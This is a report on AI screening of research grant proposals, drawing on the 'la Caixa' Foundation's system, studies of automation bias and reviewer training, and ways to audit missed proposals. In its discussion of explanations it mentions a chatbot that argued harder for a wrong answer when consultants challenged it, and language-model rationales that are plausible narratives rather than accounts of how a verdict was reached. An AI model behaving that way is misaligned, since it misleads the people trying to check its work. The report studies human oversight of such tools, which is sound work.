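In the experiment, GPT-4 produced its written reasons the same way it produced its verdict, by generating likely text, so the reasons don't record how it reached the verdict. Lane and colleagues describe them as a plausible narrative. They may still identify a real flaw, but agreeing with a fluent paragraph about a proposal's weaknesses takes a busy reviewer less work than looking for the proposal's strengths.

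*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of software that suggests changes to nurses' shifts, used eye tracking and found that users looked at the software's explanations instead of the shift plan they were supposed to check. Users welcomed the explanations, and some said the explanations increased their trust. However, the explanations did not significantly change how often users accepted advice or how confident they felt.

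A larger experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. None of the versions made people meaningfully more accurate than seeing the prediction alone did. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. This matches the MIT Solve result, although the task was different.

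Expertise seems to offer some protection when the expert can check the claim directly. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to wrong AI advice, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. DHInsights, which appears to describe the same study, reports that plausible reasoning about unclear features convinced people without clinical knowledge, whereas clinicians used the explanations to question their own decisions. A reviewer who reads that a flagged proposal "lacks a credible path to impact" has nothing as definite to check as a clinician who can look at the mole again.

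Explanations can also make people overrule a model for the wrong reasons. In an experiment that De-Arteaga describes in the McCombs School of Business's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overruled recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender rather than features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their extra overrides were no more accurate. A funder might see a similar rise in rescues if it told reviewers that a flag depended on the applicant's English, though a mistaken rescue would do fairly little harm.

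Letting reviewers question the model in a chat would be riskier. MIT Sloan reports that when Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged a chatbot's advice to check it, the chatbot argued more forcefully for its original answer, even when that answer was wrong.

### The disclosure dispute at "la Caixa"

At the workshop after the 2022 trial, the flag reviewers at "la Caixa" themselves argued that knowing an algorithm had already discarded a proposal might stop them from approaching it neutrally. They discussed the possibility of not being told.

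Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that reviewers are under pressure to agree with the algorithm, since they may have to justify a decision only when they disagree with it. They think this pressure may explain why two reviewers confirmed the flag on a proposal that later won funding. The Foundation still decided to keep telling reviewers about the flags. It considers a check for reasonable doubt pointless if reviewers don't know that there is a flag to doubt, and it fears that without this knowledge they would have to do as much work as in a full review. To counter the pressure, it reminds reviewers that wrongly removing a proposal is a worse mistake than wrongly keeping one.

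The first argument doesn't require telling reviewers which proposals the model flagged. Reviewers need to know the standard to apply, which is to send a proposal on unless they are nearly certain it would fail. A funder could set that same low bar for every proposal in the pile by asking, "Would it be a mistake to deny this one full peer review?"

Hiding the flag from reviewers withholds real information, because flagged proposals very rarely win funding. But the flag has already put the proposal up for removal. The reviewer's job is to add a judgement that the model could not make, and this judgement is more useful if the flag hasn't influenced it. The funder can consider both when it decides how much doubt is enough to overrule the model.

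The argument about workload is stronger. If every proposal reviewers receive is flagged, they will soon guess that, so a funder can hide the flags only by adding unflagged proposals, which gives reviewers more to read.

### Mixing in unflagged proposals

The Foundation did this in the 2022 trial, but only on a small scale. At least one model had flagged 94 percent of the proposals under review, so a reviewer who assumed that each proposal had been flagged would nearly always have been right.

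A more even mix of sound and unsound proposals would give reviewers a reason to look for merit. In the invented example, adding 30 unflagged proposals, about 23 of them sound, to the 30 flagged ones gives a pile in which nearly half deserve full peer review. Reviewers also could no longer assume that the model had flagged a proposal just because it was in the pile.

The "la Caixa" Foundation had 122 flagged proposals in 2025. Matching each with an unflagged proposal would add 244 checks, or about 81 hours at 20 minutes each. The removals saved an estimated 684 hours on the same assumptions, so the screening layer would still save roughly 520 hours after 163 hours of checks on both groups. At two hours per check, however, checking both groups would take 976 hours, more than the removals saved.

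The unflagged proposals mixed in with the flagged ones would go on to full peer review whatever the flag reviewers thought of them, so no applicant would be worse off. Besides helping to prevent errors, mixing could also help measure how often reviewers want to discard sound proposals.

A researcher interviewed by the HBS AI Institute proposes planting errors to keep people alert, because they often disengage as an AI system improves. The researcher has no results yet, but Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) offers some evidence for the concern. In its experiment with 181 recruiters, those with a better AI system judged job applications less accurately than those with a worse one. If the same happens in grant screening, reviewers will find it harder to catch a flagging model's remaining mistakes as the model improves.

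### Judging before seeing the flag

Several MIT Solve screeners suggested in interviews that they should form an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation. Lane and colleagues think this would protect independent judgement, especially on subjective criteria, though it might take more time and effort.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer early seems to anchor people to their own first impression instead of to the AI's answer.

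That result is mixed for radiologists, because ignoring correct advice can harm a patient, but mostly good for flag reviewers, because ignoring a correct flag only sends a weak proposal to full peer review. The danger is that a reviewer whose first impression is negative will stick to it. Unusual language makes a poor first impression on people, and it also makes models more likely to flag a proposal.

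A funder could get most of the benefit with a one-way rule. The reviewer first decides on a mix of flagged and unflagged proposals without seeing the flags. The funder then reveals the flags, and the reviewer may change a removal to a rescue but not a rescue to a removal. Seeing the flag could then only help the applicant, for instance if the reviewer realises that the model probably flagged the proposal because of an unfamiliar term. The second look is optional and needs to cover only the proposals the reviewer chose to remove, so it should add little time. Nobody has tested this rule in grant screening.

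### Hiding the score and asking for a reason

A funder that reveals the flag can still withhold the model's probability. A figure such as "96 percent likely to fail" looks precise and anchors the reviewer more strongly than a plain flag does. Showing the probability could help if low-confidence flags were more often wrong, since reviewers could then spend more time on those. But the mistakes that matter most, those caused by unusual language, may come with high confidence.

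The funder could use the probability without showing it to reviewers. For example, it could assign a third reviewer to borderline flags, or to confident flags on proposals from rare fields. Reviewers would then get more help where the model is likely to be wrong, without seeing a number they might defer to.

Asking for written justification is another inexpensive measure, if it applies to the right decision. Many organisations ask people to explain why they departed from a recommendation, which makes it easier to agree. A funder that fears wrong removals should instead ask reviewers to justify removing a proposal. Reviewers could rescue a proposal with a click, but to remove one they would have to write a sentence naming a flaw in the science, such as a missing control group. Comments such as "unconvincing" or "unlike what we fund" would not be enough.

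*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people followed wrong computer advice less often when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The study used simulated flight tasks, so the effect on grant reviewers is a guess. At three minutes each, explaining the 152 votes needed to confirm the 76 removals at "la Caixa" in 2025 would take under eight hours in total. Reviewers would also have to explain a few votes to remove proposals that a colleague then rescued.

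A reviewer who must write a sentence to justify a removal will be tempted to copy one if the screen shows 200 fluent words of reasons from the model. The funder should therefore leave out the model's written reasons, or withhold them until the reviewer has answered.

### Charts made by leaving out sections

The developers at "la Caixa" chose a different kind of explanation, based on the models' own calculations. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe two spider charts whose spokes stand for sections of the proposal, such as the abstract, the methodology or the work plan. Both charts use what they call a quality score, which is 1 minus the probability that the proposal belongs to the bottom class. A proposal with a 70 percent probability of being in that class would score 0.3.

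For the first chart, the system runs the prediction on each section alone and compares the score with the average for that section across the call. One published example is strong in its abstract, methodology and account of the state of the art, and weak in its work plan, its ethical and social section, and its section on limitations and contingency. For the second chart, the system removes one section at a time and runs the prediction on the rest. If the score rises, the missing section was lowering the proposal's score, as the ethical and social section did in another example.

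This can help a flag reviewer. If a flag depends mainly on a thin ethics section, the reviewer may reasonably decide that the fault is easy to fix and no reason to reject the proposal without considering its science. If it depends on the methodology, the reviewer knows to read that part closely. The charts come from the models' actual outputs, so they can't contain invented flaws, as text from a language model can.

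The charts show where the score changes but not why. A low score for the methodology could mean that the methods are poor, or that the applicant described good methods in the vocabulary of another field. A reviewer worried about unusual language can only tell which by reading the section. The name "quality score" can lead people to mistake a measure of resemblance to past low-scoring texts for a judgement of merit.

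Removing text also produces inputs unlike the complete proposals the models were trained on. When a proposal lacks its methodology, or only the abstract is left, part of any change in the score may be due simply to the proposal being incomplete.

Leaving out one section at a time can also hide a cause that appears in several sections. Suppose a proposal uses engineering terms in both its abstract and its methodology, and scores 0.30. It might score 0.32 without the abstract and 0.33 without the methodology, because the terms remain in the other section. Each section therefore seems to lower the score only slightly, although removing the terms from both could raise it to 0.60. Unusual language tends to run through a whole proposal, so this method is likely to miss its effect.

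Carbonell Cortés and colleagues regard limited explainability as the system's main weakness and propose methods that trace a prediction to smaller pieces of text. These methods could at least show a reviewer which words a flag is based on.

### Other things a funder could show

Knowing which words triggered a flag is most useful to a reviewer who has information about those words that the model lacks. An engineer on the panel may recognise a term as standard in engineering and can then discount a flag that rests on it. People don't always see the value of combining an explanation with what they already know. *Explanations on Mute*, from the HBS AI Institute, describes a loan experiment in which participants could pay to learn whether a gap in employment had caused an AI system's "high risk" label. When they found out that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate,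 the explanation became more valuable, but they offered 25.6 percent less for it. Their offers rose, by 23.7 percent, only after the researchers walked them through the logic.

In the main part of the same research, about 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanations. Some avoided the explanations because they might reveal discrimination that increased their bonus, a motive flag reviewers don't have. Still, a funder shouldn't count on reviewers to open an optional explanation or work out how to combine it with what they know. Asking them a direct question, such as "Does this term mean something different in the applicant's field?", would help more.

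The funder could also show reviewers the past proposals that most resemble the flagged one, along with their scores. Reviewers could then see what the comparison is based on. If the closest matches share only a disease or a few phrases with the new proposal, the flag deserves little weight. However, the old scores would anchor reviewers too, and former applicants may object to having their confidential texts reused. The funder could reduce both problems by showing short summaries without the scores.

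A warning that the text is unlike the training data is simpler and suits the problem better. It shows that the model has little basis for its assessment, not whether the proposal is good, so the reviewer has reason to set the flag aside and read with an open mind. Reviewers will notice the warning only if it is rare, so a funder might attach it to the most unusual tenth of flagged proposals, which would have been about 12 at "la Caixa" in 2025. Reviewers may wrongly take the absence of a warning as proof that the flag is right. The warning can also miss a proposal that looks ordinary overall but was flagged because of one unfamiliar concept.

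According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers suggest testing a model that gives reasons to accept a proposal as well as reasons to reject it. This would remove the one-sidedness that made the written reasons so effective at getting proposals rejected. For flag review, a funder could go further and show only the best case for rescuing a proposal, since the flag already represents the case against it. But reviewers might then rescue too many weak proposals.

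The most direct way to test whether unusual language caused a flag would be to reword the proposal. A language model could rewrite it in the programme's conventional style without changing the content, and the flagging model could then classify the new version. If the flag disappeared, the reviewer would know it had depended on the wording; if it stayed, wording would be a less likely cause. The rewriting might add or lose substance, so someone would need to compare the two versions, but only when the flag disappeared. Funders could try this on past calls before showing the results to any reviewer.

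## Training reviewers to recognise sound proposals in unfamiliar language

Reviewers of flagged proposals at "la Caixa" come from the committees whose scores trained the models, so they may dislike a proposal for the same reason the models flagged it. If so, training has to change how they read proposals, which is harder than warning them about the models.

Human and AI reviewers don't always favour the same proposals. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared proposals written by people and by AI for the same eight projects. Human reviewers gave both kinds about 3.5 on average, while AI reviewers scored the AI-written ones roughly a point higher. But the AI reviewers were general-purpose models, and a model trained on one committee's scores is more likely to score proposals as that committee does.

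### Second-language English

*Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether people rate good science lower when it is written in poor English. The researchers edited four real conference abstracts on speech and language research into standard English. To make the non-standard versions, colleagues translated the abstracts into Chinese and back, and the researchers corrected any changes to the scientific content. Scholars in related fields then rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale, knowing nothing about its author.

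In the study by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, abstracts in non-standard English received lower ratings than those in standard English. In the planned analysis, their odds of getting any given rating or better were about a quarter of those for the standard versions. But the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the 95 percent range runs from a huge effect to almost none. Only 53 people rated any abstracts, and because of a survey error, only two of the four abstracts appeared in both versions. Only one of those two clearly did worse in non-standard English. When the researchers excluded people who had not finished the survey, the effect was no longer significant. They had also made the English worse than most second-language scholars write, so the effect on a typical applicant is probably smaller.

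Larger studies of real decisions have a different weakness, because adjustments can't fully separate the effect of how well a country's researchers write English from the effect of their laboratories' money and equipment. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, cite an analysis of submissions to the medical journal *Stroke*, in which papers from non-English-speaking countries received lower scores and were accepted less often, even after adjustments for other differences.

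Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested AI reviewers by having a language model rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in several styles without changing the science, then asking six other models to review the results. Native-like and non-native-like versions got nearly identical scores, but all six models preferred the confident version of a paper to the cautious one 1.3 to 7 times as often as the reverse. One model would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21 percent of the papers, and the cautious version but not the confident one for 3 percent.

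The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedges, such as "may" or "appears to", as the originals. The non-native versions were changed less and contained no grammatical errors. The experiment doesn't show that people react in the same way, but it gives flag reviewers a reason to watch for how hedging affects their judgment, because an applicant who writes that a drug "might perhaps slow" a disease may have the same data as one who writes that it "will halt" it.

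### Subject and choice of words

Reviewers can also penalise a proposal for where the research takes place or whom it studies. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examined peer reviews in natural language processing, the field that builds language software. An automatic classifier found bias about the language studied in 0.37 percent of reviews of papers on English, and in 14.79 percent of reviews of papers on a single other language. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a reviewer can't object that a paper on English should have studied English instead. Still, most of the bias was negative, and it resembles the complaint that the flagged 2022 winner at "la Caixa" was too local.

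Word choice can matter even when the English is perfect. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation hides applicants' names from its reviewers, yet women's proposals received lower scores than men's. Philanthropy Women's *Why Men Got Picked Over Women in a Blind Review* describes an analysis of 6,794 proposals. Reviewers preferred "broad" words, which appear in proposals on many topics, to "narrow" words, which are specific to particular topics. Men used more broad words, and women used more narrow ones.

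The working paper behind that article, *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (2019), by Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, found that differences in wording statistically accounted for the gap. The wording that earned higher scores did not predict more innovative work afterwards, so it is hard to defend as a sign of quality. These findings are correlations, because nobody rewrote the proposals and had reviewers score them again.

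A follow-up study, *Gender Differences in Scientific Communication and Their Impact on Grant Funding Decisions* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2020), compared 6,931 Gates applications with 12,589 to the NIH. Women's abstracts again differed slightly from men's. For instance, they were more readable and more concrete, by 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations. But the features associated with funding differed sharply. Applications with concrete language did better at Gates, while those that concentrated on fewer medical subjects did better at the NIH. A trainer therefore can't give reviewers a list of words to distrust, because the list would depend on the programme.

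### Novel proposals

Some unusual language comes from an unusual idea, and experts are wary of unusual ideas too. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues took over part of a grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, which gave 2,130 scores. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identity. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues measured novelty by how often a proposal combined medical keywords that no earlier publication had combined.

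Slightly novel proposals did better than conventional ones, but highly novel proposals did worse. In an earlier draft of the study, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points on average, and they attributed less than half of that drop to doubts about feasibility. They could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse bets on average. Later findings are mostly similar. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) lists studies that found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council and for scientists with novel work at a Swiss funder.

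In the experiment, evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, about as much as novelty did. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. That matters for training because the obvious remedy for unfamiliar language is to ask a specialist, who may score the proposal more harshly.

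### What "la Caixa" tells its reviewers

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want reviewers of flagged proposals to know that the models can flag a sound proposal for its unusual language, and that wrongly removing a proposal is a worse mistake than wrongly keeping one. They want the foundation to repeat both points when it recruits reviewers.

The two winners that reviewers missed in 2022 are not a fair test of this advice. At the workshop afterwards, the reviewers asked for guidelines that strongly emphasised unusual projects, which suggests that their existing guidelines did not. But a warning about the models' mistakes could hardly have saved one of the two winners, because the models had not flagged it and only the reviewers had misjudged it.

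In the first live round, reviewers overruled the model on a larger share of flagged proposals than in the trial, but almost none of these proposals reached an interview. The advice may have made reviewers more lenient without making them better at recognising sound proposals.

Suppose 6 of 30 flagged proposals are sound, and that a reviewer recognises 70 percent of sound proposals and mistakenly rescues 20 percent of weak ones. There are two ways to bring the 70 percent up to 85. The reviewer can lower the bar for everything, or learn to tell the two kinds apart. If impressions of merit follow bell curves, the results are:

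| Reviewer | Sound proposals rescued, of 6 | Weak proposals rescued, of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any advice | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| More lenient | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Better at telling them apart | 5.1 | 4.8 |

In this example, making reviewers more lenient saves 0.9 sound proposals but requires five more full reviews. If one sound proposal in ten wins and a winner is worth fifty reviews, the gain is worth 4.5 reviews, slightly less than the five it requires. Making reviewers more discerning saves as many sound proposals with only 0.9 more reviews. However, training would have to widen the gap between how sound and unsound proposals look to the reviewer by half a standard deviation, which is a lot to ask of a course.

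### What trials of training have found

Training has a poor record of improving peer review. The Cochrane review *Reviewer training for improving grant and journal peer review* (Hesselberg, Dalsbø and colleagues, 2023) found ten randomised trials, only two of them with grant reviewers, and concluded that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the best-known trials of reviewer training, conducted with reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Some attended a workshop, some studied a training package at home, and the rest had no training. All of them then reviewed a paper into which the researchers had inserted nine major errors. Trained reviewers found about three of the errors and untrained reviewers about two, but this benefit had disappeared six months later.

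That is acceptable for a funder that runs one competition a year, because it can train its reviewers just before each round. In the same trial, 84 to 92 percent of trained reviewers recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 76 percent of untrained reviewers. Rejection was reasonable for a paper full of planted errors, but a course that teaches people to find faults could easily make flag reviewers confirm more flags. Most existing courses for peer reviewers are therefore a bad model for training flag reviewers.

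Teaching people a shared standard makes their ratings more accurate. In frame-of-reference training, which employers use for staff appraisals, raters learn what each point on a scale means, score practice cases and compare their scores with those of experts. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, calculated that it improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, used more studies and found an average improvement of 0.50, which means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69 percent of untrained ones. These experiments mostly tested people soon after training, so they provide little evidence of how long the benefit lasts.

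Training can also help grant reviewers. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed a short training video to some of the 75 public health professors in their study. Those who saw it used the NIH's rating scale more accurately and agreed with one another more, whether they were experienced reviewers or novices. However, the professors scored short summary descriptions, which are much easier to score than real proposals.

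When a funder rescues a proposal if either reviewer wants to, training that makes reviewers agree more can cause the pair to miss more sound proposals. Suppose training cuts each reviewer's miss rate from 30 to 25 percent but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.6, because both have learned the same standard. The chance that both miss a sound proposal then rises from 13 to 17.5 percent, even though each reviewer has improved. The risk is greatest if committee veterans supply the "correct" scores for the practice cases, because reviewers then learn the committee's own preferences.

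The evidence on automation bias is slightly more encouraging. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) taught people using a simulated cockpit about this bias and the mistakes it causes. The training made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from the computer, the error that matters in flag review, but they still missed problems the computer didn't report. Pairs did no better than individuals, which is a good reason to have flag reviewers decide separately.

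Seeing the model make mistakes may teach reviewers more than a warning would. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer make mistakes during practice checked its later advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. The participants could check the computer against instrument readings, but a flag reviewer has no such readings to consult.

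### A programme for flag reviewers

No funder appears to have tested a course for people who review flagged proposals. This section suggests one, and some parts of it have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Part of the training | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Restate the proposal in plain words | None from grant review |
| Separate faults of expression from faults of reasoning | None; rating clarity separately was probably not enough in one small experiment |
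| Name the kind of unusual language | None |
| Ask someone from the field | Indirect, from experiments on how specialists judge proposals |
| Practise on past flags | Trials of practice with other tasks and machines |
| Find out what happened to the proposals | Mostly discouraging, from journals |

Before forming a view, the reviewer writes three short sentences in everyday words saying what the applicant wants to find out, how, and what result they expect. The reviewer then judges this plain version, so that the applicant's style doesn't affect the judgement. However, a generous expert may repair the proposal while restating it, for example by assuming a control group that the applicant never mentions. The reviewer should therefore be able to point to a passage in the proposal that supports each sentence, and leave a gap where there is none.

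The reviewer then lists the proposal's faults and asks whether a good editor could fix each one without talking to the applicant. An editor could fix a missing article, a strange metaphor or a hesitant tone, but not a missing comparison group. Only faults that an editor couldn't fix should count towards removal. Adding a box for clarity to the form isn't enough, because participants in the experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues rated clarity separately and still seemed to mark down the science for its language. However, they rated the science first. Reviewers might find it easier to set aside their complaints about the language if they wrote them down first, though nobody has tested that order.

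Once reviewers identify what makes a proposal's language unusual, they know what to do next. If the English is rough, they only need to read more slowly. If the proposal has a local focus, they need to ask whether its result would hold elsewhere. If it uses vocabulary from another discipline, or its topic is too new for the committee to have seen, they may need outside help.

Boudreau and colleagues found evidence that rankings by the experts closest to a proposal's field were more meaningful than the averages of larger, less expert groups, especially for the best proposals, even though those experts gave lower scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), however, found in *Choose Your Moments* that the closer a project was to researchers' own field, the more they favoured disagreement among its reviewers. They showed experienced biomedical researchers real project abstracts with invented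 review scores and asked which projects to fund. The researchers accepted an average score 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, if the variance of the scores was higher by 1, which is the difference between two reviewers giving 5 and 5 and giving 4 and 6.

A specialist who sees many faults in a proposal may still think it worth the risk. A flag reviewer who asks "Is this any good?" will mostly hear about the faults. A narrower question is better, such as "Is this a normal method in your field?" or "Could this experiment answer the question?" The specialist can answer in a few minutes, and the flag reviewer still makes the decision. If no specialist is available before the deadline, the reviewer's doubt is a reason to rescue the proposal.

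### Practice and feedback

The practice cases should be real flagged proposals with known peer review scores. "la Caixa" has 116 from the 2022 trial. The foundation could produce more by training the models without one past year's proposals and then running them on those proposals to see which they flag. Individual scores are noisy, so a trainer should pick cases that several reviewers clearly liked or clearly disliked. The trainer would need the former applicants' permission to use their texts, or would have to disguise the texts.

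About half of the training cases should be proposals that the model flagged correctly, because a course made up only of wrong flags would teach reviewers to overrule every flag. Some of the correctly flagged proposals should also be oddly written. Reviewers may remember how proposals fared in the years they sat on the committee, so they should get cases from other years.

Another exercise could be based on the method of Macharla Vasu and colleagues. The trainer has a language model rewrite a few sound proposals in unusual wording and checks that the scientific content is unchanged. For each proposal, half of the reviewers read the ordinary version and half read the rewritten one, without knowing that there are two. If the reviewers vote to remove the rewritten versions more often, they have seen bias in their own decisions, which is harder to dismiss than a slide about other people's. With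 a dozen reviewers and six proposals, the comparison can reveal only a large bias, so an even result wouldn't show that the reviewers are unbiased.

The lead researcher of the Gates study has suggested training reviewers to be less swayed by style, according to Philanthropy Women. A funder could also use an exercise like this to test whether such training works, by repeating it with new proposals at the end of the course and again a year later.

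Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher (2002), in *Effect of Written Feedback by Editors on Quality of Reviews*, ran two randomised trials at a medical journal and found that written feedback from editors did not improve later reviews. That feedback told reviewers how an editor had rated their work. Flag reviewers could instead see the peer review score of each proposal they rescued, next to the restatement and reasons they wrote at the time. This more definite feedback might teach them more, although it would cover only the proposals they rescued.

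The whole programme would take little time. If a dozen reviewers shared the 244 checks that "la Caixa" needed in 2025, two hours of practice each would take 24 hours, and five minutes for each restatement would add about 20. The total is about 6 percent of the reviewing time that the removals saved that year, by the earlier estimate.

### Two invented abstracts

Suppose the models flag this proposal, from an engineer who used to work on sewers:

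> A shunt is a drain. In a sewer, the pressure ripple flattens weeks before the flow stops, and we will look for the same flattening in shunts that carry fluid out of the brain. On the bench, we will foul 60 shunts with protein and leave 20 clean. Then we will read the ripple every week for a year in 50 patients whose new shunts contain a pressure sensor, without showing the readings to their surgeons. If the ripple does not flatten at least two weeks before a blockage, we will drop the idea.

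A hurried reviewer sees references to sewers and fouling, and an abandoned idea. The proposal doesn't mention a biomarker, an unmet clinical need or earlier work on shunts, and it doesn't sound like anything the committee has funded. The reviewer already knows that three models rated it as weak, writes "not competitive, poor grasp of the clinical context" and confirms the flag in four minutes.

A trained reviewer starts by restating the proposal in plain language. The applicant wants to know whether a weaker pressure pulse gives early warning that a brain shunt will block. They will compare blocked and clear shunts in the laboratory, then take weekly readings from 50 patients. They expect the pulse to weaken at least two weeks before a blockage, and will drop the idea if it doesn't.

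Put this way, the proposal is for an ordinary and rather careful study. The clean shunts are a control group. Keeping the readings from the surgeons prevents an unproven signal from influencing their decisions to operate. The brusque last sentence states in advance what would prove the applicant wrong, which many polished proposals never do. An editor could fix the references to sewers in ten minutes.

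The proposal also raises doubts. If a third of the shunts blocked within the year, the study would have only about 17 blockages to learn from. The sensors might also drift. The reviewer can ask an engineer whether a flattening ripple is a recognised sign of a clogging pipe. Whether 17 blockages are enough is a question for full peer review, so the reviewer overrules the model and sends the proposal there.

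The next flagged proposal in the pile is just as strange:

> Every drain has a temper, and a shunt in the brain has a bad one. We will teach it calm. We will coat 50 shunts with a film that persuades protein to keep moving, then fit them in 50 patients. Smooth sewers run longer, so smooth shunts will too. After a year we will ask the surgeons who fitted them whether the drains seem calmer. Any shunt that still blocks will show that the film must be thicker.

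The hurried reviewer removes this proposal too, for the same reasons. The trained reviewer also removes it, but only after trying to restate it. The aim is clearly to find out whether a coating prevents blockages, but the method has gaps that rewording can't fill. No patients get an uncoated shunt for comparison, nobody tests the film on the bench before implanting it, and the surgeons who fitted the shunts judge the result by impression. The expected result is a bigger problem, because a blocked shunt would count as a reason to use more film, so nothing could show that the coating doesn't work.

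A reviewer who had learned only to give odd language the benefit of the doubt would have rescued both proposals. The models might make the opposite mistake and pass the flawed proposal if the applicant hired an editor to reword it. "A first-in-human study of an anti-fouling shunt coating, with surgeon-assessed performance at twelve months" sounds much like a project that wins grants, but the study still has no control group.

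## Measuring missed proposals and letting applicants appeal

A trainer who uses the two shunt proposals knows in advance which one a reviewer should rescue, but in a live round nobody knows which proposals should be rescued. The reviewers will probably never find out, because a proposal they remove gets no peer review score.

### Why the worst errors stay hidden

The funder can count the weak proposals that flag reviewers rescue, because specialists give them low scores a few months later. But specialists never score the proposals that flag reviewers remove, so the funder can't tell how many of those were sound. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision being tested also determines which outcomes anyone sees. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they can't see whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

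This gap pushes funders towards stricter models. Staff at "la Caixa" can see that about 30 percent of the proposals reaching full peer review are immature, and a stricter model would catch more of them. But they have no list of the sound proposals they would lose as a result. A funder that keeps adjusting its model to let fewer immature proposals through will tend to lose more sound ones without noticing.

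Some evidence of missed proposals could come from public grant databases, which would show whether a removed project later won a grant from another funder. The original funder could compare how often this happens with the rate for applicants who had full peer review and scored just above the bottom class. The comparison needs few resources, but it takes years. Most applicants also improve a proposal before trying again, so a later win doesn't prove that the first version was sound.

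### What a rescue rate means

The rescue rate is the one figure that every live round produces. It depends on three things the funder doesn't know: the share of flags that are wrong (s), the share of sound flagged proposals the reviewers rescue (h), and the share of weak ones they rescue by mistake (f).

Rescue rate = s × h + (1 − s) × f

Very different situations can give the same result. The invented cases below all have 122 flags, the same number "la Caixa" had in 2025, when its rescue rate was 38 percent.

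| Situation | Wrong flags | Sound ones rescued | Weak ones rescued | Rescue rate | Sound proposals lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor model, skilled reviewers | 40% | 80% | 10% | 38% | 10 |
| Good model, cautious reviewers | 10% | 92% | 32% | 38% | 1 |
| Reviewers who choose at random | 20% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 15 |
| Good model, skilled reviewers | 5% | 80% | 6% | 10% | 1 |
| Poor model, rubber-stamping | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 44 |

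Setting a target for the rate at which reviewers rescue flagged proposals would be a mistake, because they can reach any target by rescuing a few more, regardless of merit.

The reviewers' individual votes could help show whether they chose proposals at random. If both had voted at random in 2025, often enough to produce 46 rescues, they would both have voted for only five or six of them, and the other 40 or so would have rested on a single vote. If the records contain, say, 20 unanimous rescues, the reviewers are responding to something in the proposals. That could be merit or only a shared taste, so the check can't establish skill. The Foundation could run this check on its existing records, but it has not published how many rescues were unanimous.

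It also helps to track changes in the rate. If it jumps from 20 to 45 percent after the model is retrained, while the reviewers and instructions stay the same, the new model is the most likely cause. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want the funder to log every flag, whatever the reviewers decide, which would make such comparisons possible.

### Four ways to look for missed proposals

To learn how many sound proposals it loses, a funder must either obtain outcomes for proposals that screening would normally stop, or test its reviewers on proposals whose quality it already knows. The time estimates below use the volumes of the 2025 round and assume three hours for a full review and 20 minutes for a check.

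| Check | What it measures | Extra cost | Main ethical difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel trial | Errors of the model and the reviewers | The whole year's saving, 228 full reviews | Almost none |
| Full review of one removal in five | Sound proposals lost in live use | 45 full reviews, 135 hours | Only some applicants get a second chance |
| 20 planted sound proposals | Reviewers' errors only | 40 checks, 13 hours, plus preparation | Deceiving reviewers, reusing confidential texts |
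| Comparison of groups | Unequal removal rates | A few hours of staff time | Collecting personal data |

A parallel trial, such as the one at "la Caixa" in 2022, leaves no applicant worse off, because the flags have no effect. But reviewers may take less care when nothing depends on their votes, and the result applies only to the version of the model tested. The models are retrained every year, so the 2022 trial tested predecessors of those now in use.

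The funder could repeat the trial every five years. Over time this costs about as much as auditing a fifth of removals every year. The trial gives scores for all the flagged proposals at once, but the yearly audit reveals a bad retraining sooner, so it is the better choice for a funder that retrains annually.

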